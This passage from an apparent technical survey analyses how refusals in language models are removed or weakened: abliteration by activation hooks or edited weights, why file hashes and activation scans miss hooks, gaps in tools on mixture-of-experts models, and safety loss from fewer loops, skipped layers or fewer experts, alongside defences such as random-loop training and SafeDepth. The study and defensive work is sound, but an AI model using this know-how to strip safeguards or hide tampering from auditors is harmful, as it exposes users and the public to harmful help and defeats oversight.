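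They also added d to the residual stream while the models read harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. When asked about the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the removal and addition tests show that refusals depend on this direction and that adding it is enough to cause them. The researchers chose r partly for its performance on both tests, though on different prompts, and they describe the result as an existence proof. They don't claim to know what r represents, and it could be closer to "harm" or "danger" than to refusal itself.

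Subtracting d from every vector also stops refusals, but it disturbs harmless requests more than projection does. Suppose a harmless request in the two-dimensional example produces (1, −0.5), which has a component of only 0.2 along r. The projection moves it slightly, to (0.88, −0.66). Subtracting a fixed 2r moves it to (−0.2, −2.1), which has a component of −1.8 along r, a value that may never have occurred in training. In the experiments, subtraction prevented refusals about as well as projection but made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

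The attack's success rate also depended on the system prompt. Llama 2's default system prompt includes instructions to be safe and avoid harmful content. On a standard benchmark, the attack success rate for Llama 2 7B was 22.6% with this prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. The higher figure is the relevant one for deliberate misuse, since operators write their own system prompts.

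For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 243 harmful requests with harmful answers, which took about ten minutes on one GPU. Stock refusal phrases disappeared, and the classifier rated only 8% of answers as safe, so fine-tuning worked slightly better than the hook. However, the hook requires no training and no harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues put the cost of their method at under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model and concluded that it makes misuse only marginally easier. This supports the view that pipeline tampering gives a deliberate operator little that fine-tuning would not.

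### The same change stored in the weights

The operator can make this change permanent and then throw the hook away. Each component that writes to the residual stream multiplies some internal vector t by a matrix W and adds the result:

h_after = h_before + Wt

Suppose earlier steps have already removed r from h_before. Then only Wt can bring it back, and the hook's job reduces to removing r from Wt:

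h′_after = h_before + Wt − r(r · Wt) = h_before + W′t, where W′ = W − r rᵀW

W′ is the original matrix W with the component along r removed from each column. If W has the single column (2, 1) and t is 3, the unedited matrix outputs (6, 3), and the hook changes this to (2.4, −1.8). Editing the column first gives (0.8, −0.6), and multiplying that by 3 also gives (2.4, −1.8).

The operator can instead edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the token embedding matrix, so that none of them writes r and no hook is needed. Abliteration usually means this permanent edit. Arditi and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the hook, so their results for the hook also apply to the edited weights.

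Removing the refusal direction with activation hooks produces the same answers as editing it out of the weights, so the difference between pipeline tampering and weight editing is partly where the change is stored. A definition of tampering that covers only modified weights would leave out the hooks. A developer who claims that a model resists abliteration should want the claim to hold for both methods.

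An operator can fold the projection into the weights because it is the same linear operation on every request. But a hook can also include conditions, whereas an edited matrix affects every request that passes through it. The steering settings in *vLLM Hook v1* can differ from one request to the next, so a host could remove refusals for one customer and serve the normal model to everyone else from a single copy of the weights.

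### What a file check can find

Editing the weights to remove the refusal direction leaves evidence in the model's files, whereas a hook that does the same job leaves those files unchanged. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) compared an abliterated copy of GLM-5.3-Flash, a large open-weight model, with the original release and found that 24,921 of the 76,108 arrays of numbers in the files had changed.

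| | Activation hook | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Identical to the release | Many arrays differ |
| Hash of the weight files | Matches | Does not match |
| Extra material | Code and a stored vector | None |
| Moving to other software | Someone has to rebuild the hook | The change travels with the files |
| Scope | Can vary by request | Every request |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing a single bit produces a different one. A matching hash is therefore good evidence that a file is the official release, but a mismatch is poor evidence that a file is dangerous. Messenger (2026) points out in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* that quantising a model or converting it to another format also changes the hash. Many people download converted copies, for which a mismatch means very little.

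Messenger proposes examining the model's activations instead. The tool runs pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through the model and measures how far apart the two groups of activations are, since safety training tends to separate them. In cross-validation on 14 models, it classified 10 correctly. Its basic check missed an abliterated copy of Gemma 2 9B, in which the groups were still far apart but along a somewhat different direction. It also missed a fine-tuned model that complied with 97% of harmful test requests.

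The tool does not cover attacks that leave the weights unchanged. If an auditor loads the official weights into clean software and scans them, the model will pass, because the hook is in different software. The scan can catch a hook only if it runs inside the system that answers real requests. An operator who suspects a supplier's code can run it there, but a host's customers can't. Even then, a hook that acts only on certain requests could stay inactive during the scan.

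### Does it work on a 320-billion-parameter model?

The 2024 experiments used dense models, in which every token passes through the same weights. Many large open-weight models now use a mixture of experts. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion total parameters, 288 experts in most layers, and a more complicated residual stream. Shi and colleagues used it to examine three assumptions behind abliteration: that an attacker can find every matrix that writes to the residual stream, that the stream is a single channel to which each component adds its output, and that one direction accounts for refusal.

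Finding every matrix turned out to be the main practical difficulty. Common abliteration tools search for matrices by name, and they overlook the experts because the model's software packs those matrices together in a different form. The experts make up more than 99% of the matrices that write to the stream. The researchers used hooks to measure what happens when an attacker covers only some of the groups:

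| Where the hooks removed the direction | Refusals on 256 harmful prompts |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.9% |
| Attention only | 91.0% |
| Dense and shared parts only | 93.4% |
| Experts only | 80.1% |
| Attention, dense and shared parts (what a name search finds) | 88.3% |
| All of them | 17.3% |

The three groups account for a drop of about 20 percentage points separately, but almost 78 together. This may be because later layers can still pick up the direction as long as any group keeps writing it, though the experiment doesn't establish this. An attacker using an older tool would see no error message, but the model would still refuse most requests. A defender who audits the weights with the same kind of search would miss the same matrices.

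The residual stream in GLM-5.3-Flash has four parallel channels, which the model mixes at each layer. This mixing did not interfere with removing r, because it multiplies each channel by a single number and adds the results. If no channel contains r, no mixture of them does either. A design that rotated vectors while mixing them could reintroduce r.

The evidence for a single direction is more mixed. With the edit stored in the weights, refusals fell by 41 to 89 percentage points across seven sets of requests, but the model still refused 8% to 48% of requests. Removing a random direction barely changed refusals, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the model, although the researchers tried only one random direction. Most of the remaining refusals were for certain subjects. On one benchmark, the edited model still refused 62% of requests about violence and 50% of those about sexual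 content, but only 15% of those about illegal goods. Removing up to 12 directions fitted to the resistant subjects still left 20% to 47% of refusals on those subjects, measured on 73 test prompts.

On another benchmark, the edited model refused none of 31 requests about cybercrime and 3 of 19 about chemical and biological subjects. The refusals that remained offer little reassurance, because most of them did not concern the most serious kinds of misuse.

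The experiment also shows that hooks and weight edits are not always exactly equivalent. GLM-5.3-Flash ships in a low-precision format, and rounding the edited weights back into that format restores part of the direction. In one comparison, hooks left 3.1% of refusals, while the first saved version of the edit left 18.8%. More careful processing lowered that to 9.4%. Hook placement also matters. Hooks that acted only at the end of each layer left 26.5% of refusals, compared with 17.4% for hooks on every component that writes to the stream, probably because parts of a layer can read the direction before a hook at the end removes it.

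These numbers all come from one model, and another AI model graded the answers. The researchers' company, OrcaRouter, had already published the edited model. The researchers found no loss of ability on four tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but each test used only 150 to 500 questions, and one result is compatible with a drop of 3.7 points.

### Are newer models harder to abliterate?

The developer of one recent removal method says that older techniques based on a refusal direction are "woefully inadequate" on the latest models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tests this claim on five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Each model got the same search budget and the same limit on how much its behaviour could change on harmless prompts. An automatic judge counted the remaining refusals on 972 harmful prompts.

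After direction-based methods were applied, the newer releases' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than their predecessors'. Only the OLMo increase was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. Gemma's increase came entirely from requests for malicious code, and on public sets of harmful prompts the newer model was easier to abliterate. With the newer method, which adjusts the weights directly instead of removing a direction, the differences ranged from −26 to +34 points, based on one run per model.

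So there is no general trend toward resistance for developers to count on. The test also favours the defender somewhat, because a determined attacker could search for longer than Young did. Some resistance to weight edits may come from a model's architecture rather than its safety training. Certain models rescale a component's output before adding it to the residual stream, which can restore part of a direction that the edit removed. A hook acting on the stream itself wouldn't have this problem, so results for edited weights may understate what hooks can do to the same model. Some researchers now train models specifically to keep refusing after abliteration.

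Young also reviews the dispute over whether refusal is a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found a cone of directions that control it. Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them produced almost the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Both findings can be true, since a model may represent several kinds of refusal while one direction is enough to switch most of them off.

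### When a refusal turns into something else

A model that stops refusing requests doesn't necessarily help with them. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) studied Gemma 2 9B's refusals of harmful requests and its refusals to reveal the system prompt. The directions for these two kinds of refusal are about 75 degrees apart. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's values into many separate features, and switched off the 250 features most closely tied to each kind.

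Switching off the features for system-prompt questions cut refusals of those questions from 100% to 35%, as measured by a check for typical refusal phrases. But grading by a model showed that the answers had mostly changed in style. Outright refusals fell from 65% to 40%, while deflections, which avoid the question without openly declining, rose from 35% to 50%. Only 10% of answers were neither, so the change would hardly have helped someone who wanted the system prompt.

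This result doesn't carry over directly to dangerous requests. When Khindkar and Povarova switched off the features for harmful requests, refusals of those requests fell from 100% to 55%, and the answers became measurably more compliant. The drop was smaller than in the 2024 experiments, but this doesn't contradict them, because those experiments removed a direction at all layers, while Khindkar and Povarova changed features at only one. They also had only 10 to 20 test prompts in each category.

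In another experiment, researchers added the direction for harmful content while the model read questions about its system prompt. The model kept refusing, but words such as "harmful" and "illegal" became about four times as common in its answers. Adding a random direction of the same size did not have this effect. The direction for harmful content affects both whether the model refuses and how it words a refusal, and a test that counts refusal phrases can fail to distinguish these effects.

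Arditi and colleagues had run into a similar problem. After abliteration, Gemma 7B responded to a request for a bomb tutorial with something like a bath bomb recipe. The phrase check counted this as a successful attack, but the safety classifier correctly rated it as harmless. Abliteration can release a model's existing knowledge, but it doesn't add skill. In a test on security tasks cited by Young, removing one direction raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but raised the task performance score only from 46% to 50%.

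Removing the refusal direction can also change behaviour unrelated to refusals. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell by 1 to 6 points for all 13 models in the 2024 study. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) examined a decision-making task that the original models never refused in 10,800 attempts. Abliterated versions from two model families both made more optimistic decisions. Their expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other, which is hard to explain if abliteration only made the models less inhibited.

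### The spread of abliterated copies

Most people who use an abliterated model didn't make it. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the largest platform for open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, a report for the news site Transformer (Stokel-Walker, 2026). "Heretic" refers to a free program that automates abliteration. In October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking, but left up other abliterated models from the same creator. People disagree about whether the platform's rules allow such models.

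Stokel-Walker also cites Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request when its safeguards were removed. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, objects that removing refusals doesn't mean anyone will use the model to do harm. Arditi told Transformer that he felt "a bit torn".

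*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), from the security company 10a Labs, identified 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies of them. The count includes fine-tuned models as well as abliterated ones, and an AI model did the sorting. Automation seems to have greatly increased the rate of publication. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month before Heretic appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, mostly without visible coordination with the original creators. Deleting an original therefore does little, because the copies remain under other accounts and in other formats.

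More uploads don't necessarily lead to more use. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. New applications began to increase in mid-2025, months before Heretic, as Ollama made such models easier to install. Easy installation probably mattered more to developers than the supply of models.

The abliterated models in these counts have edited weights rather than hooks. Edited weights are much better suited to distribution because they survive compression and run in ordinary software without extra code. A hook has to fit the program that runs the model. *Undercurrent*, for example, relies on undocumented parts of vLLM and has to check that its developers have tested the installed version. A supplier could still share a hook's vector, and could poison it, but the recipient would need software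 that applies it. Hooks make more sense for hosts and for operators who run their own models, since neither has to publish anything. The thousands of models on Hugging Face therefore can't be used to estimate how many people remove refusals with hooks.

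## Fewer loops in recurrent-depth models

An operator can also weaken refusals by accident. In recurrent-depth models, one architecture setting controls how much computation goes into each token, and lowering it to save money can make the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

### One block of weights, used repeatedly

In a conventional language model, each layer has its own weights and every token passes through each layer once. A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped model, feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block. Each pass is a loop:

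s_{k+1} = f(s_k, x)

Here x is the input, s_k is the model's internal state after k loops, and f is the shared block. After the last loop, a final layer turns the state into scores for the next token. Every loop uses the same weights, so the number of loops can change between runs without changing the weight files.

Looping makes a small model more capable. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a family of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that run their whole stack of layers four times. On most benchmarks these models match conventional ones with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In tests on artificial data, looping made models better at combining the facts they had but did not help them store more.

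Four loops take about four times as much computation as one. According to its model card, ByteDance's *Ouro 2.6B* runs four loops by default, and users can change this number in the configuration file to trade performance against computation time.

Ouro can also decide for itself when to stop. After each loop t, a small "exit gate" estimates the chance λ_t that the model should stop there, given that it has got that far. The chance of having stopped by loop m is

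C(m) = 1 − (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2)…(1 − λ_m)

The model stops at the first loop where C(m) reaches a threshold the operator chooses, or at the fourth loop if C(m) never reaches it. If the first three estimates are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, then C is 0.3, 0.65 and 0.86. A threshold of 0.5 stops the model after two loops, while 0.9 makes it run all four. According to the model card, vLLM does not support stopping at a threshold, so an operator using vLLM would have to lower the loop count for every request.

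No attacker is necessary here, only an operator who lowers the loop count to cut costs and doesn't repeat the safety tests.

### The loop-count study

In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects refusals. They tested four Ouro models, covering both sizes with and without the extra reasoning training indicated by "Thinking" in a model's name. They also tested Huginn-0125, which repeats only a middle block and ran an average of 32 loops in training.

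The researchers used 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from public collections. They included 100 pairs matched by topic, so that a model could not separate these by subject alone. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, a model trained to judge safety, labelled the answers, and a simple check looked for common refusal openings. The main measure is the refusal gap:

G = Pr(refuse | harmful) − Pr(refuse | harmless)

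A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a gap of 80 percentage points. The gap is zero for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing, so it measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Azizi and colleagues also report harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that receive real help, and accuracy on 120 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark.

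Running fewer loops produces more broken text, and a grader can mistake rambling for harmful help when it contains no refusal. The researchers discarded any answer in which more than 25% of three-word sequences repeated earlier ones in that answer, or more than 2% of neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. At full depth, this filter kept at least 92% of answers.

They measured refusals in four ways, because the loop count also affects how long the answers are. In the first, the model answered normally. In the second, they cut its reasoning short and made it write an answer. In the third, they trimmed each prompt's answers to the same length at every loop count. In the fourth, the model generated no text, and they compared the probability of a fixed refusal with that of a sentence that begins to comply.

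The main results come from normal answers, after filtering:

| Model | Loops | Maths problems solved | Refusal gap (points) | Harmful compliance | Answers to harmful prompts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 78.3% | 73.7 | 7.9% | 92.3% |
| | 2 | 70.0% | 56.5 | 23.6% | 88.1% |
| | 1 | 43.3% | 26.4 | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 77.5% | 82.7 | 3.8% | 100% |
| | 2 | 69.2% | 64.4 | 20.5% | 99.2% |
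| | 1 | 30.8% | 13.3 | 62.2% | 37.7% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 80.0% | 83.4 | 3.5% | 100% |
| | 2 | 78.3% | 80.1 | 5.4% | 100% |
| | 1 | 51.7% | 46.3 | 34.4% | 96.2% |

Ouro-1.4B-Thinking solved 93 of the 120 maths problems with four loops and 83 with two. But it gave harmful help in 10 of 260 answers with four loops and 53 of 258 with two. An operator who checked only the maths score would see a modest loss while halving the computation, and would miss the increase in harmful answers.

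The larger models stayed safer with fewer loops. Halving the loops of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking raised harmful compliance by only about two percentage points. Compliance reached 34.4% with a single loop, but the model also lost more than a third of its maths score, which an operator would probably notice. Ouro-2.6B without the extra training followed a similar pattern in the equal-length test, with harmful compliance of 9.0% at two loops and 36.1% at one. The evidence that an operator could lose safety without noticing therefore comes mainly from the two 1.4-billion-parameter models.

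Huginn-0125 originally complied with harmful requests so often that removing loops could hardly make it less safe, so the researchers first trained it to refuse. After that training, its harmful compliance rate was 3.1% at 32 loops, 4.0% at 8 and 19.4% at 4. An operator could therefore remove three-quarters of the loops before harmful compliance rose much.

The three methods that generate text agreed closely at two loops or more. The fourth confirmed the effect in both 1.4-billion-parameter models but found none in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. By this method, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking preferred the complying sentence for 40.5% of harmful prompts at four loops and 77.0% at one, while the figure for harmless prompts barely changed. A larger grader from the same family, which applied a stricter standard for harmful help, put the rate for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at 2.7% with four loops and 16.3% with two, a sixfold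 rise.

### Does refusal fail before other abilities?

Azizi and colleagues conclude that these models lose refusal sooner than any other ability the researchers measured. To test this, they compared how much of its refusal gap and maths score each model kept at one loop. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 16.1% of its refusal gap and 39.8% of its maths score. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference of 23.7 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 43.0). The differences for Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking were 19.4 and 9.0 points, but both intervals included zero, so chance could explain them.

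That one result also relies on the condition with the most broken text, where the filter left 98 harmful and 75 harmless prompts. At two loops, where the filter removed almost nothing, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking still kept less of its refusal gap (78%) than of its maths score (89%). The comparison also depends on the maths test. Grade-school problems are fairly easy, and scores on a harder test might have collapsed before refusals did.

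As a control, the researchers removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B, a conventional model, to show that the loss came from looping and not just from less computation. Removing a quarter of the layers cut its maths score from 73.3% to 0.8%. Harmful compliance fell too, but the reduced model could hardly answer anything, so it is a poor comparison for one that still works.

Removing only one or two layers gave a more useful test. With two of its 28 layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 62.5% of its maths score and 89.4% of its refusal gap, whereas the looped models kept more of their maths score than of their refusal gap. However, only 35% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to harmful prompts passed the filter. With one layer removed, nearly all of them passed, but the difference between the shares of maths score and refusal gap it kept was no longer statistically clear. A second conventional model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct,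 kept clearly more of its refusal gap than of its maths score after losing one layer.

Azizi and colleagues' inference that refusal is the last ability to fail in a conventional model seems too general. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) tested small models after permanently removing some of their layers, and the refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell in every model family, from 66–97% to 29–51%. The order in which abilities fail could depend on how many layers are removed, which ones, and any later training.

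### Recognising harm without refusing

The looped models seem to detect harmful requests early. Azizi and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to separate harmful from harmless prompts. They evaluated it by AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the AUC was 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four, so almost all of the information was available after the first loop.

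The refusal direction takes longer to form. The researchers computed this direction after each loop and measured its similarity to the direction at full depth, on a scale where 1 means the two are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. After one loop, the similarity was 0.486 for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.842 for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. On this account, the early state contains the information that a request is harmful, but not yet in the form that leads to a refusal.

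Removing the direction at full depth cut Ouro-1.4B's refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 13%. Adding it back at one loop raised Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's refusals of harmful requests from 32% to 91% and of harmless requests from 49% to 69%. A random direction of the same size had much less effect on the gap between the harmful and harmless refusal rates.

The account is less convincing for the other combinations. Removing the direction lowered refusals only from 98% to 75% in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95% to 89% in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Adding it to Ouro-1.4B or Ouro-2.6B-Thinking at one loop increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts. So the removal test works well in one model and the addition test works well in another. Azizi and colleagues also suggest that models whose refusal direction forms earlier keep more of their refusals. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking fits this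 pattern, but Ouro-1.4B kept more of its refusal gap than Ouro-1.4B-Thinking despite having the lowest similarity, 0.412.

Zhu and colleagues had suggested a different explanation, that Ouro-1.4B has trouble telling harmful prompts from harmless ones when it runs few loops. In their plots of the model's internal states, the two kinds of prompt moved further apart with each loop, and most unsafe answers came from prompts near the boundary. But the plots show only the directions in which the states vary most, while a probe can use any direction, so the two findings could both be correct.

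### When more loops make attacks easier

Zhu and colleagues gave the Ouro models 330 harmful requests at one to eight loops and found that answers became safer as the loop count rose, even beyond the four loops used in training. A year later, Azizi and colleagues incorrectly wrote that no earlier work had measured safety by loop count.

This doesn't mean that extra loops add safety without reducing capability. *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts*, a set of measurements on Ouro-1.4B, shows the model's maths score peaking at four loops and falling to almost zero by 20, when the output turns into repetition. A model whose output is incoherent can't give useful help with harmful requests either.

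Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, complicate the picture further. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, used three automated methods to search for jailbreaks against the Ouro models at each loop count, then tried every jailbreak at all four. These are the average attack success rates:

| Model and type of request | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
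|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, plain | 25.9% | 39.3% | 26.9% | 24.4% |
| Ouro-1.4B, jailbreak | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B, plain | 41.1% | 21.7% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Ouro-2.6B, jailbreak | 48.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% |

Results for plain requests show no steady trend as the number of loops increases. Jailbreaks work much better with more loops, possibly because a model running a single loop is too weak to follow their elaborate instructions, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

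Azizi and colleagues found the reverse with a fixed jailbreak that asks the model to speak as an immoral fictional character. At four loops, the jailbreak raised harmful compliance in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking from 8.0% to 71.7%. At one loop, compliance under the jailbreak was 83.0%. The studies also disagree about plain requests to Ouro-1.4B, for which Azizi and colleagues saw harmful compliance fall from 27.0% at one loop to 7.9% at four. The studies used different prompts and graders, and Wang and colleagues graded every answer, including broken ones. It is unclear which difference matters most, but fewer loops do not always make a model less safe.

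Safety training can widen the variation between loop counts. Wang and colleagues trained Ouro-1.4B with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. Reducing the trained model from four loops to two lowered the jailbreak success rate from 35.4% to 2.7%, but raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts in one test from 1.6% to 63.2%.

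### Repairs while the model runs

The exit gate runs about as many loops on harmful requests as on harmless ones, so it does not protect users by giving harmful requests extra loops. At the setting that exits earliest, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking averaged 2.44 loops on harmful prompts and 2.40 on harmless ones. Across all models and thresholds, the difference was at most 0.058 loops.

Azizi and colleagues count the gate as a failed repair, which is fair if the aim is to direct computation toward harmful requests. But on Ouro-1.4B, the setting that exited earliest averaged about 1.85 loops and kept a refusal gap of 70.3 points before filtering, close to the 71.2 points at full depth. They estimate that fixed loop counts with the same average computation would give 46.6 points. The gate had little advantage on Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and was slightly worse than fixed loops on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. An operator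 who wants to save computation on Ouro-1.4B may do better with the gate than with a lower fixed loop count for all requests.

If someone could pick the best loop count for each prompt after seeing all the results, Ouro-1.4B would reach a refusal gap of 89.6 points with an average of only 1.52 loops. No real system can see the results in advance, so the researchers simulated a more limited one. It was given the correct label, harmful or harmless, for each request and used one loop count for each group. At best it beat a fixed loop count by 11 points, and at some budgets it did worse.

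### Training at random depths

Ordinary safety training corrects the model's output only after the last loop. Azizi and colleagues compared this with training that picks one loop at random for each example and corrects the output there. Both versions trained a small set of added weights on the same data, which paired 1,200 harmful requests with refusals and included 1,200 ordinary examples. For Ouro-1.4B the results were:

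| Loops | Safety training | Harmful compliance | Harmless requests refused | Refusal gap (points) | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None added | 27.0% | 40.0% | 26.4 | 43.3% |
| 1 | Last loop | 0.9% | 86.5% | 11.8 | 31.7% |
| 1 | Random loop | 0.8% | 58.5% | 39.9 | 30.0% |
| 2 | None added | 23.6% | 15.1% | 56.5 | 70.0% |
| 2 | Last loop | 1.2% | 44.9% | 53.9 | 61.7% |
| 2 | Random loop | 1.2% | 27.5% | 70.1 | 66.7% |
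| 4 | None added | 7.9% | 15.0% | 73.7 | 78.3% |
| 4 | Last loop | 0.4% | 23.6% | 74.1 | 80.0% |
| 4 | Random loop | 1.5% | 17.6% | 79.7 | 78.3% |

Both methods nearly eliminated help with harmful requests at every loop count, but at one loop, last-loop training did so by making the model refuse almost everything. Random-loop training left the model better able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and this advantage held when the researchers repeated both methods with three random seeds. The random-loop model still refused more than half of harmless requests at one loop, so the practical benefit is at two loops or more. Its maths score at four loops averaged 75.0% over the three seeds, a little below the 78.3% in the table.

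On Huginn-0125, random-loop training kept harmful compliance at or below 4.0% at every loop count from 1 to 32. But at one loop the refusal gap was only 0.3 points, so the model refused harmful and harmless requests about equally often. At four or more loops, last-loop training gave a somewhat larger refusal gap, although it allowed 19.4% harmful compliance at four loops. Random-loop training is a good way to prevent a sudden loss of refusals on this model, but it doesn't make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

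Wang and colleagues tried a similar idea with less success. They extended DPO by averaging its training signal over all four loops, and the average attack success rate on Ouro-1.4B was 21.9%, compared with 21.1% for ordinary DPO. The training data might explain the different outcomes, since Azizi and colleagues trained directly on refusals, whereas 44% of Wang and colleagues' preference pairs consisted of two unsafe answers. The randomness probably doesn't explain them, because picking a random loop for each example and averaging over all loops push the weights in the same direction on average.

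The paper's own method, SafeBridge, gives each later loop a small set of separate weights and lets it reuse the state from the second loop, which had been safer after ordinary safety training. It also labels each training answer as safe or unsafe and emphasizes the loops that perform worst. SafeBridge cut the average attack success rate to 4.6% on Ouro-1.4B and 9.9% on Ouro-2.6B. These results and those from random-loop training suggest that developers can make refusals far less sensitive to the loop count, but that covering every loop in training is not always enough.

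These repairs address accidents, but an operator who wants harmful answers can still use prefill or hooks. All the evidence comes from models with at most 3.5 billion parameters, and Azizi and colleagues leave open whether much larger looped models would behave the same way.

### Skipping layers in conventional models

Operators of conventional models can save computation by skipping layers. Some systems add a trained router that decides which layers to run for each token. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) tested two such systems, FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, on Llama 3 8B. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests, the full model gave unsafe answers 8.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for FlexiDepth and 31.3% for DiffSkip. FlexiDepth reduced the model's maths score only from 70.4% to 65.7%. So a conventional model can also lose much of its safety while keeping most of its ability, at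 least when developers have trained it to cope with missing layers.

Skipping layers increased unsafe answers most while the model was reading the request. When Li and Harris made FlexiDepth run every layer during that stage, unsafe answers fell from 41.7% to 9.6%. Running every layer only while it wrote the answer lowered them to 36.4%. In a test that restored one skipped layer at a time, restoring some layers cut unsafe answers from 50.0% to 21.9%, while restoring others made no difference. *SABER* (Joshi, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2025) weakened refusals by adding a connection between two layers, without skipping any.

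As in the looped models, a probe could detect harmful requests well before the model settled on an answer, reaching an AUC of 0.946 halfway through the layers. Li and Harris found that skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into harmful help in six cases and left the refusal unchanged in 170.

Their own system, SafeDepth, trains the router for safety as well as efficiency. When the model gives an unsafe answer, the training procedure changes some of the router's decisions about which layers to run, generates a new answer, and trains the router on the changes that made the answer safe. The original weights stay fixed, and small added networks replace the skipped layers.

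| | Full model | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | 8.3% | 41.7% | 30.2% |
| Unsafe answers, human-written jailbreaks | 9.0% | 55.4% | 25.3% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 4.4% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Maths problems solved, GSM8K | 70.4% | 65.7% | 66.6% |
| Computation on WildJailbreak (trillion operations) | 3.97 | 7.07 | 5.34 |
| Computation on GSM8K (trillion operations) | 3.70 | 3.19 | 2.60 |

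SafeDepth is clearly better than FlexiDepth, but on WildJailbreak it still gives unsafe answers more than three times as often as the full model. It also saves no computation there, because its answers are about twice as long as the full model's. On maths problems, it uses 30% less computation than the full model.

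## Expert routing and swapped weight matrices

Mixture-of-experts models don't use most of their network on any given token, and whoever controls the pipeline can change which parts run. They can also build one model from the weight matrices of two. Neither method requires changing the weight files the developer released.

### How a router picks experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the sub-networks, or experts, replace the single feed-forward block of a conventional layer. For each token, the router scores all of them and runs only the k with the highest scores. Their combined output is

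y = Σ w_i f_i(x), summed over the k selected experts

Here x is the token's vector, f_i(x) is the output of expert i, and w_i is the weight on that output. Some models use the router's scores directly as weights, while others rescale the weights of the selected experts so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, whose scores for some token are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The model normally runs two experts. A and B each push the token's vector 2 units along the refusal direction, while C and D don't push it at all.

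| Experts that run | Total push, raw scores as weights | Total push, rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (normal) | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| A only (k lowered to 1) | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| A and C (B blocked) | 0.8 | 1.33 |

Lowering k changes a, the architecture settings. Blocking an expert requires a hook on the router, so it changes h. Lowering k can weaken refusals even if no expert specializes in them, because with raw router scores the remaining experts contribute less in total.

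### Running fewer experts to save money

Lowering k makes a model faster, and in vLLM it takes one line of configuration. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, measured what this does to refusals in nine models. They kept about two thirds of the usual experts, as an earlier study of speed and accuracy recommends, and sent 472 harmful requests, both plain and inside jailbreaks. Under a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers, harmful answers became significantly more common in three models:

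| Model | All usual experts | About two thirds | Two thirds, but all at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 46.6% | 65.0% | 46.0% |
| OLMoE | 24.2% | 33.7% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 43.6% | 50.2% | 44.2% |

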